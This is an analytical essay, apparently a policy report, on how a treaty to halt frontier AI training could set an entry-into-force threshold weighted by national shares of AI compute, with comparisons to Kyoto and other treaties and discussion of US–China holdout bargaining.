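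Sometimes the willing states write a new treaty. In December 2011 Britain vetoed a change to the EU's treaties that would have tightened budget rules and required unanimity. The following March, 25 of the 27 members signed a separate agreement, the Fiscal Compact. It needed ratification by any 12 of the 17 countries that used the euro, so not even Germany could block it, and it entered into force on 1 January 2013. Britain gained nothing from its veto. The others could easily go ahead without Britain because it did not use the euro and its absence made little difference to them. If a country stayed outside an emissions treaty, its pollution would still matter as much as before.

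A treaty can also set a threshold that describes the required states instead of naming them. The EU's Unified Patent Court required 13 ratifications, including those of the three members with the most patents: Germany, France and Britain. Britain ratified in 2018 but withdrew in 2020 after leaving the EU. The other governments interpreted the rule as now requiring Italy, which had the next most patents and had already ratified, and the court opened in June 2023. Kyoto's fixed total allowed no such replacement. Replacing a state that drops out makes a threshold easier to meet, as recalculating Kyoto's total would have done, but this did little harm to the court because it could work well enough without Britain.

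Unlike all of these, trade measures make it costly to stay outside a treaty. The Montreal Protocol banned its parties from importing the chemicals it controls from countries that had not joined, and later from exporting to them. A country outside could avoid the limits, but it would lose customers and suppliers. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* describes a similar effect in Atlantic tuna fishing. When members stopped importing tuna from ships registered in non-member countries, the ships' owners pressed their governments to join. Belize, Honduras and Panama were among the countries that joined.

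The same study examined 647 environmental agreements and found that those with more restrictive trade rules gained more new parties and more amendments. This correlation may reflect other differences between the agreements. For instance, governments have a stronger commercial interest in joining a treaty about a traded chemical than one about polar bears.

The Montreal Protocol gained 151 parties after it entered into force, but the study cites earlier work in which Beron and colleagues (2003) doubted whether the trade rules were the reason. Funding is an obvious alternative explanation. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries switch to other chemicals, and China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

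A trade ban also starts only once the treaty is in force, so it cannot directly help the treaty meet its threshold. But it can change what a holdout expects to happen afterwards, and a high threshold strengthens that effect. The countries that had ratified Montreal by January 1989 accounted for about four-fifths of world consumption, so a country that stayed outside stood to lose most of its market. The same ban under a treaty covering a tenth of consumption would have put little pressure on holdouts.

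## A threshold weighted by share of AI compute

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips to train and run AI models. Training the most capable ("frontier") models takes a great deal of it, and a few countries hold most of the world's supply, just as a few countries produced most Annex I emissions in 1990. An agreement to halt frontier training could therefore copy Article 25 and enter into force only once the states that had ratified it held a set share of the world's compute. But at Kyoto's figure of 55 per cent, the United States could meet this condition alone or block it by not ratifying.

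### Entry into force or activation

The threshold could decide when the treaty enters into force, as Kyoto's did, so that the duty to stop training begins on the same day as the treaty's other provisions. Alternatively, the treaty could enter into force early, on an easy condition such as a number of parties, with the duty to stop taking effect only once the parties hold enough compute. A treaty of this second kind is a standby halt agreement, and its activation is the moment the duty to stop becomes binding.

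A standby agreement lets governments complete the slow steps early. After governments had settled Kyoto's rules, another thirteen months passed before enough countries had ratified for Russia's decision to matter. With a standby agreement, parliaments would already have consented, so activation could follow within days. Governments could also use the time to set up an inspectorate and count chips, much as the signatories of the test-ban treaty have built monitoring stations. The weakness is that a government may ratify a duty without much thought while it is dormant, then look for a way out when it is about to bind.

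### Entry rules in the published drafts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book, would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps in training). States would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and researchers commonly measure AI compute in "H100-equivalents".

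States would have 120 days from entry into force to register these clusters, but none of the draft's fifteen articles sets out what would bring the treaty into force. The draft is only an illustration, and its writers admit in the notes that they are not well versed in international law. They accept that governments might prefer the standby approach, with steps that only keep the option of a halt open, but they reject it, arguing that the situation is already out of hand.

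The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where both men work, published a longer version in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It centres on a coalition led by the United States and China, so it identifies the most important states by name.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a treaty that would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, regardless of which states ratified. If the first two were Fiji and Tuvalu, this would do no harm, since the treaty would bind only them. But if they were the United States and Fiji, American developers would have to stop at the cap while Chinese developers could exceed it.

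The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council members. This low threshold is enough because the convention deals mainly with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, comes closest to having an activation rule. An international network of AI safety institutes would audit large models and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A judgement about danger would trigger the pause, regardless of participation. A standby halt could add a participation requirement, so that a dangerous test result would have no effect until enough states had joined.

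None of these provisions weights states by their compute. The "compute thresholds" throughout this literature are limits on a single training run. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed limits for international agreements ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and none of them depends on a state's share of the world's chips.

### How much each country holds

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China 15 per cent. The estimate used data that Pilz and colleagues (2025) assembled for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The data covered about 10 to 20 per cent of global cluster performance, according to *US vs China*, a website that uses them, and probably miss more in China than elsewhere. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because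 little information about China's computing infrastructure is public.

A newer estimate tracks chips through customs records and production data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. The two estimates use different methods, so they do not show that China's share fell from 15 to 10 per cent.

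The newer figure also averages over several years. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, puts the American share of new compute at 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

Smuggling is the largest known source of error in estimates of China's compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. The total would be between about 1.6 million and 2.9 million across Epoch's range. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's capacity at 17.1 million, so China's share could be between about 9 and 17 per cent, depending on smuggling alone.

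### What each threshold would require

If the threshold were 55 per cent of AI compute, a treaty could enter into force without states holding up to 45 per cent, so China's share is far too small for it to block the treaty alone. To make China's ratification necessary, the threshold would have to be above 85 per cent if China holds 15 per cent of compute, or above 90 per cent if it holds 10 per cent.

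| Threshold (per cent) | Needed if the US holds 75, China 15 and others 10 | Needed if the US holds 72, China 10 and others 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | The United States | The United States |
| 80 | The United States, and 5 points from anyone | The United States, and 8 points from anyone |
| 86 | The United States and China | The United States, and 14 points from anyone |
| 91 | The United States, China, and 1 point from others | The United States, China, and 9 points from others |

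With a threshold of 55 per cent, the United States would have all the power on the Shapley-Shubik index. This result does not depend on precise data, because the United States would fall below 55 per cent only if the rest of the world had more than twice the compute that it has in the newest estimate.

A threshold that requires both powers is much more sensitive to the data. With the older shares, any threshold above 85 and up to 90 per cent would require the United States and China and no other state. With the newer shares, the threshold must be above 90 per cent to make China indispensable, but the two powers together hold only 82, so they would also need other states with more than 8 of the remaining 18 points. Those states could then delay the treaty as well.

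A threshold can require the United States and China but no other country only if China holds more compute than all the smaller holders combined. The newest estimate puts China well below that level, but the range that allows for smuggling reaches it. If China really held 17 per cent, and the extra 7 points had been counted as belonging to countries other than the United States, the smaller holders would together hold 11 per cent. A threshold above 83 and up to 89 per cent would then require only the United States and China. The effect of such a threshold would therefore depend on how many chips smugglers had moved.

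Counting only American and Chinese compute would avoid this, much as Kyoto counted only Annex I emissions. The United States would then hold about 88 per cent of the total and China 12, so any threshold above 88 per cent would require both. But the treaty might as well name the two states or describe them. For instance, it could require ratification by states with 55 per cent of world compute, including the two with the largest shares. That rule works with either set of shares, and if another state overtook China, that state's ratification would be required instead. Like a list of names, the rule gives each required state a veto.

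### Location, owner, user or maker

Kyoto attributed emissions to the country where they occurred. Compute is harder to attribute, because a chip in Malaysia may be American-designed, Taiwanese-made and Singaporean-owned, and may run a Chinese developer's model.

| Basis | United States | China | Others | Threshold that would make China indispensable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, May 2025 | 75 | 15 | 10 | Above 85 |
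| Location, compute supplied since 2022 | 72 | 10 | 18 | Above 90 |
| Owner, late 2025 | At least 71 | 11 | Up to 18 | Above 89 |
| User, rough illustration | 72 | 12.5 | 15.5 | Above 87.5 |

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The American total must be higher, because it also includes companies such as SpaceX. The Chinese figure comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses Epoch AI's ownership data but measures compute in gigawatts of power. Less efficient chips use more power for the same work, so this probably overstates China's share. If other American owners hold more than about 7 per cent of the world's AI compute, China's share would exceed that of all the remaining countries combined, and a threshold could again single out the United States and China.

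Use is different again. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. If the 10 per cent located in China is the other four-fifths, Chinese users have 12.5 per cent in total. (The table moves the difference from the other countries to China and leaves the American share unchanged, although American companies also use data centres abroad.)

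Almost all of the overseas compute that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia. A share based on use could therefore change quickly. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for supplying chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. If the United States enforces the rule strictly, then even if no chips are moved, China's share by use will move back towards its share by location.

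The shares are more extreme if compute is counted by who designed the chips. Nvidia chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's compute and Google and Amazon chips much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI. American designers would therefore account for nearly all of it. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

If the treaty instead counted compute by where the chips are made, Taiwan would hold nearly all of it, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations and could not deposit an instrument with its Secretary-General, so the threshold might be impossible to meet. The Pacific tuna convention solved a similar problem by letting Taiwan take part as a "fishing entity", but China would have more at stake in a treaty on AI.

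Location is probably the best basis for a halt. The government of the country where a data centre stands can send inspectors and cut off the power, whoever owns or rents the machines. Location is also easier to check than the identity of a tenant behind several shell companies. Negotiators would need to use the same basis for every state, since counting Johor's chips for both Malaysia and China would be the kind of double-counting that Article 25 had to prevent for the European Community.

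### A frozen or an updated table

Kyoto's negotiators could freeze their reference table because emissions change slowly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock grows at the same rate, the chips counted in a frozen table will make up 16 per cent of it after two years and less than 0.2 per cent after seven, about as long as Kyoto took to enter into force.

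The shares matter more than the totals, and the shares could also change fast. Suppose China starts with 10 per cent and receives a fifth of all new compute for two years. For every 100 units in the original table, the world would then have 625, of which China would hold 115, or 18.4 per cent. A frozen table would still count China at 10 per cent. Other states could meet an 85 per cent threshold without China and believe that at most 15 per cent of the world's compute was outside the agreement, when China alone held more than 18 per cent.

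The error could also go the other way. If China received only 5 per cent of the new compute, it would hold 5.8 per cent of the total after two years but keep its veto under any threshold above 90 per cent, just as Russia kept its 1990 weight.

An updated table would avoid these errors but would reward states for building data centres by giving them more influence over the treaty. Updating could also let an outsider end a halt, if the halt could lapse when the parties' share fell below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 85 per cent and the parties hold 90 per cent of AI compute but stop buying chips. An outsider with the other 10 per cent would need to increase its stock by about 60 per cent to push them below the threshold, which would take about six months at the recent rate of growth. A halt should therefore not lapse automatically because an outsider has bought more chips.

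A standby agreement could use fresher data than an ordinary treaty. The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has states update their chip registers at least every 90 days. States would start submitting these registers only after the treaty entered into force, so the data could be used for activation but not for entry into force. The treaty would therefore first have to enter into force another way, such as through ratification by a set number of states or by the United States and China.

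The registers would still cover only the parties, so calculating a share would also require an estimate of the compute held outside the treaty. A treaty could avoid this by setting its threshold as a fixed number of H100-equivalents held by the parties, much as Estrada's October 1997 draft used an absolute quantity of emissions. Inspectors could verify that number without visiting any state that had stayed out, but at the current rate of growth in compute, the threshold would soon become much too easy to reach.

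### Why chips are harder to count than carbon dioxide

AI compute lacks two advantages that carbon dioxide emissions had as a basis for the threshold. Governments calculate most emissions from the coal, oil and gas a country burns, which they already record for taxes and energy statistics. The threshold also used emissions from 1990, which nobody could change in 1997 by building or hiding a power station.

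AI compute has no agreed unit. Chips can calculate at different levels of precision, and how a chip compares with the H100 may depend on the level used. The draft treaty uses 16-bit numbers, while ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses 8-bit ones and warns that memory and software also affect what a chip can do. The choice of unit could matter a lot for China, which received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, according to Banyan Hill, but less than 10 per cent of the computing power. Newer measures, such as the capacity to run AI agents, could change the shares again. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold worldwide in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold.

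Trade records do not always agree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips diverted to Hong Kong and China, worth about $13.4 million. That is less than 1 percent of the gap in the customs data, but C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

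Two analysts at ChinaTalk estimated China's compute. One added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity abroad. The other started from how much computing China's AI services and training runs appear to need. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The second estimate assumes that a fifth of China's chips are working at any moment, but its author considers anything from 10 to 30 per cent plausible. At 10 per cent the total would be about 5.6 million, and at 30 per cent about 1.9 million. ChinaTalk is confident in the final number only to within an order of magnitude.

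A treaty would make the data worse in some respects, because governments would know how the numbers would be used. A state that wanted a veto might exaggerate its compute, while one that planned to keep training in secret would understate it. Military users might report nothing. Inspections would help, but only in states that had already agreed to them.

### What such a threshold could deliver

A participation threshold can assure a state that it will not have to stop alone. This matters more for AI than for emissions, because a government that halts while its rival continues may fall behind militarily as well as bearing the burden of a benefit that others share. A 55 per cent threshold would give this assurance to every state except the United States. The others could ratify knowing that nothing would bind them until the United States had joined, but the United States' own ratification would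 meet the condition, so it could become the only large AI power to stop. Also requiring ratification by 55 states would not help, because the other 54 could all be states without a frontier developer.

To give the United States and China the same assurance, the treaty would have to require both to ratify before it took effect. It could set a threshold above 90 per cent or, more reliably, name or describe the two countries.

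The rule could also guarantee that a halt covered most of the world's capacity for training. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, so a state's share of all compute is not the same as its share of frontier training. This matters less for a halt, because operators could switch to training many of the chips they now use to answer questions or recommend videos. But frontier training needs large clusters, so not all compute is equally suitable. In ChinaTalk's model, rented chips are a fifth of China's total compute but a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models. A table that counted only large clusters would fit the purpose better, but it would encourage states to split their clusters into smaller ones.

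Neither benefit gives the parties any control over states outside the treaty. An outsider with 1 per cent of emissions does about 1 per cent of the climate damage, but 1 per cent of the world's AI compute, about 171,000 H100-equivalents, is enough for large training runs. If those chips worked together at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about four hours. In 17 days they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the level above which the Biden administration made developers report their training. A country with a tenth as many chips could complete the same run in less than six months. If MIRI is right that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", a treaty covering 99 per cent of compute could still fail completely.

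The parties would have more influence over the supply of new chips. The draft published with the book presumes that they will refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states that stay out. If the United States and Taiwan applied such a ban, an outsider would find it very hard to expand. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028. The important states for this purpose are those that make chips and chipmaking equipment, but a threshold based on data centre location might not include them.

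A ban on new sales would not remove the chips an outsider already had. Those chips would also become more useful over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a given model, as Scholefield and colleagues note. The draft therefore goes beyond trade measures and would, as a last resort, let parties sabotage or attack the AI hardware of a state trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state had ratified.

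## Holdouts under a compute-weighted threshold

A threshold of 55 per cent of AI compute would put the United States in the position that Russia held under Kyoto. A threshold above 90 per cent would put China in that position too, and a very high one would let a country with a few large data centres hold up the treaty. Washington and Beijing are not negotiating a halt. The agenda for their November 2026 talks covered safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a channel for emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). What they would want in return for ratifying a halt treaty can therefore only be inferred, but their bargaining over chips, minerals and tariffs since 2025 gives some idea.

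### What the holdouts might demand

The newest estimate puts 72 per cent of AI compute in the United States, 10 per cent in China and 18 per cent elsewhere, so any threshold above 28 per cent requires American ratification. The United States would probably want China's participation most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead at around seven months. A 55 per cent threshold could be met without China, so an American government that waited for China to ratify first would only be seeking protection that the threshold does not provide.

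The United States might also ask to keep its lead. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins". After Trump's November summit with Xi Jinping, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An exemption for existing models would help preserve that lead, and the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already includes a partial one. It limits the further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for new ones, but does not ban their use. Because American models are ahead, this exemption would preserve an American advantage even if it applied equally to every country.

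Either power might want its armed forces exempted. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement implies that both militaries will keep using AI, which makes a request for an exemption plausible, though Bessent did not mention one. An exemption would be a major concession, because inspectors cannot rule out that a military data centre is training a frontier model unless they can monitor it.

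A holdout could also ask for easier withdrawal terms. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must remove its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre, so that members can respond if an outsider starts to catch up.

China's main demand would probably concern chips. In August 2025 it wanted Washington to relax controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, as part of a trade deal, according to The Irish Times' *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025). In a similar exchange that November, the United States suspended for one year a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Bessent said in an interview quoted by Kharon that this was "in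 return for" China suspending its licensing system for rare-earth exports.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that the truce was then sustained in part by a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing. The United States strained that understanding on 16 November 2026 with its licensing rule for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. But a week later the ministry extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, though only for two months. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical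 minerals* (2026), the analyst Bonnie Glaser notes that the suspension now ends at roughly the same time as the tariff truce. The short extension also lets China ask for concessions again in January.

It is less clear which chips China would accept in exchange. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they are allowed to buy, because they are trying to develop their own. But before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. Chinese developers evidently still want foreign computing power. Beijing may care more about memory and chipmaking equipment, which would help its own manufacturers.

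The draft treaty would give China part of this simply for joining, since it presumes approval for sales of AI chips between parties, though not for sales of chipmaking equipment. Yet American officials say export controls are not up for negotiation. A halt might weaken their objection, because inspectors would monitor the chips and stop anyone from using them for frontier training. But the chips would still be in China if it left the treaty, and a government that withdrew to resume training would have little reason to hand them over.

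A holdout could easily add unrelated demands, as Russia did with its trade terms. The United States wants China to buy more farm goods, ease its curbs on rare earths and release two detained Americans, while Xi presses Washington over Taiwan, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. In November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Lowering that tariff would not weaken the halt, but American concessions on Taiwan could make the treaty impossible to ratify in Washington.

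A state that hosts data centres would become pivotal only if other states refused to join. With a threshold of 91 per cent and both powers inside, states holding up to 9 of the other 18 points could stay out. If states with 7 points refused outright, any remaining state with more than 2 could block the treaty alone. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. A pivotal host might therefore ask for relief from those licences, compensation for idle data centres or a seat on the treaty's governing council. The council in MIRI's proposed agreement is expected to expand to include states with "specific leverage over AI development", so a pivotal host could cite its leverage to argue for a seat.

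### The cost of waiting

Thirty months passed between the Kyoto Protocol's 55th ratification and Russia's. AI could change much more in that time than the climate did. A model's task horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) estimate that this horizon doubles about every four months. The table applies that rate and the recent 2.5-fold annual growth in AI compute to delays from the climate treaties.

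| Delay | Months | Doublings of the task horizon | Growth in the task horizon | Growth in AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto, from the 55th ratification to Russia's | 30 | 7.5 | 180-fold | 10-fold |
| Kyoto, while Russia alone was missing | 23 | 5.8 | 56-fold | 6-fold |
| Paris, from adoption to entry into force | 11 | 2.7 | 6-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Kyoto's 90-day waiting period | 3 | 0.7 | 1.7-fold | 1.2-fold |

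After 30 months, a system that could do one-hour tasks at the start could do tasks that take a person more than four working weeks. Even the 90-day waiting period, which made no practical difference to Kyoto, would substantially delay a halt.

These figures depend heavily on the trend continuing. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would grow about 19-fold in 30 months instead of 180-fold. The estimates also come mostly from software and cyber tasks with clear measures of success, and a longer horizon does not make a system proportionally more dangerous. A serious accident might persuade governments to ratify much sooner than Russia did, while a run of useful products might delay them.

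Delay would matter more for an AI halt than it did for Kyoto, whose targets began only in 2008. A halt would leave the world with whatever models exist when it starts, and governments could not easily undo the training of the most capable ones. A country with leading AI developers would also gain capability every month it held out, whereas Russia could not sell its allowances until the Protocol took effect. Such a country's main reason to ratify quickly would be its own fear of the technology.

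### Building, hiding and training before the treaty binds

A compute threshold gives states a reason to acquire chips before the count. Suppose the threshold is 86 per cent, so that a state needs more than 14 per cent to block it alone. If nobody else added any chips, China could rise from 10 to 14 per cent by adding about 800,000 H100-equivalents. These would cost about 25 billion dollars at the 2025 price of roughly 500,000 dollars for 16 H100s, which is not much for a veto over frontier AI. China could not legally buy that many American chips, so it would have to make its own or smuggle them in. It would also have to add chips faster than everyone else. If the rest of the world's stock grew 2.5-fold in the year before the count, China's would have to grow nearly 3.7-fold.

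A year's warning could be enough time to build, since Finke reports that the fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months. Negotiators could remove this incentive to build by counting compute as of a date before the talks began, as Kyoto did with 1990 emissions, but a compute table goes out of date within a year or two.

A state that wants others to halt without it has a reason to hide chips, because hiding them lowers its official share of compute. Suppose the United States has 72 per cent of all compute, China 12 and the rest 16, and the threshold is 90. China can block the treaty by staying out, since the others have only 88. If it hides a quarter of its chips, the world total appears to fall from 100 to 97, and the others' 88 becomes 90.7 per cent of that. The treaty then takes effect without China, the others stop training, and China carries on with more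 compute than they think it has. The draft's chip registers and its ban on concealing clusters would start too late to protect this count.

The other danger is that the pivotal state keeps training while its partners wait. Some of them might already have started to close facilities or cancel investments in preparation. Because the pivotal state chooses when the agreement takes effect, it could finish its largest training run, ratify the next day and keep the model under an exemption for existing models. Developers in every other country would also have a reason to rush. Finke makes a similar point about agreements with a fixed expiry date, since developers could use the remaining time to prepare for a restart.

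Negotiators could reduce this risk by exempting only models trained before the treaty's adoption. Inspectors would then have to establish when each model was trained, using records that its owner controls. The Vienna Convention's ban on defeating a treaty's purpose would also have more force than it had for Kyoto, because a signatory that built superintelligence before the treaty took effect would defeat a halt completely. By then, however, a legal complaint would be of little use.

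### Testing the remedies

**A lower threshold** would prevent China or a host country from blocking the treaty by refusing to ratify. At 80 per cent, for instance, the treaty could enter into force without any one country except the United States. But the United States would lose its assurance that China will stop too. Removing the American veto would take a threshold of 28 per cent or less, and at 28 every other country would have to ratify. The treaty could then enter into force without covering most of the world's frontier training.

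**Naming the United States and China** removes the hosts as potential holdouts. It also ends the race to gain weight, since extra chips would no longer count. But up to 18 per cent of the world's compute could remain outside, and the two powers would keep their vetoes regardless of their shares. The test-ban treaty shows how long named states can block a treaty, though it names 44, and agreement between two governments should be easier to reach.

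**Separate conditions for separate blocs** can set the hosts' share without affecting China's veto. The treaty could require ratification by the United States, China and states with a third of the compute held elsewhere. Hosts with up to 12 of the 18 points could then refuse without blocking the treaty, compared with 9 under a single threshold of 91 per cent. However, the parties would no longer be assured that nearly all compute was covered, and the hosts left outside could together have more compute than China. Adding a third bloc for chipmakers would be unwise, because Taiwan could then block the treaty.

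A deadline after which willing states may proceed limits how long China or a host can hold out. The Pacific tuna convention allowed three years. At the four-month rate, the task horizon would double nine times in that period, so an AI deadline would have to be a matter of months. However, if the treaty automatically binds the ratifiers at the deadline, they lose the assurance that persuaded them to ratify. The Senate would have good reason to reject the treaty at the start if China's refusal could eventually leave the United States halting alone. The ratifiers could instead meet at the deadline and decide whether to go ahead, as the timber agreement provided. That would protect them, but China could then expect the United States to vote no and would feel little pressure to join.

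Provisional application weakens the bargaining position of any holdout whose main threat is delay, because the others can start without it. But if it covered the halt itself, the first states to stop would have no assurance that others would join them. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to accept that while the other was outside. Monitoring is a better candidate. States could apply the chip registers, inspections and ban on concealment from the day they signed, as Kyoto's governments started the CDM before the protocol entered into force. This would not remove anyone's veto, but it would make the count harder to manipulate and activation faster. A signatory would mainly give up secrecy about its data centres and the chance to gain weight by deception. Once both powers had signed, the scheme could also freeze the size of training runs at current levels, which would stop a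 pivotal state from using the wait to pull ahead.

**Chip restrictions on outsiders** put the most pressure on hosts, whose data centres depend on imported chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which members would withhold large quantities of the most advanced chips from states that did not meet international safeguards. Such restrictions would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

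China already faces US restrictions, so threatening to impose them adds little, but offering to lift them once it joins could be a strong inducement. If Washington refuses to negotiate over them, ratifying would bring China no relief from them. China can also retaliate. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), and its own export controls helped to make Washington back down in 2025.

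Restrictions do not lower the participation a treaty requires, but they may make a halt harder to verify later. After the November 2026 rule, shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent as investors anticipated demand for domestic chips. The more China builds its own supply chain, the less the other parties can learn about its compute from their own sales records.

### The case that drafting cannot help

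A sceptic could reply that a halt without the United States might be worthless, because it would leave out most of the world's compute and the most advanced developers. The American veto would reflect real power, since the other states would have to persuade Washington even if the treaty had no threshold. A clause that let them proceed without the United States would only let them bring an ineffective treaty into force.

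This is right about the United States and mostly right about China. If China is only six or seven months behind, an American government has reason to insist that it take part, whatever the treaty says. Russia's position under Kyoto was different. Its target required no cuts, so its absence would have done the climate little harm, and much of its bargaining power came from Article 25. A host that became pivotal because a few other states had refused would be in a similar position. Its chips could still support dangerous training runs, but so could the chips of other states of the same size that the threshold allowed to stay out. Careful drafting of the threshold can remove the veto that such a host would hold.

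How the treaty is drafted can also change the choice the United States faces. If China had ratified a treaty that would bind it as soon as the United States joined, and inspectors were already counting chips in both countries, the United States could no longer argue that halting would give China the lead. The United States and China partly answered a similar objection when they jointly ratified the Paris Agreement.

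This approach would work only on a government that wants to stop but fears stopping alone. Trump has said the United States must win the race. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A government that expects to win has no reason to ratify even if its rival has, and the only concession likely to satisfy it is permission to keep training.
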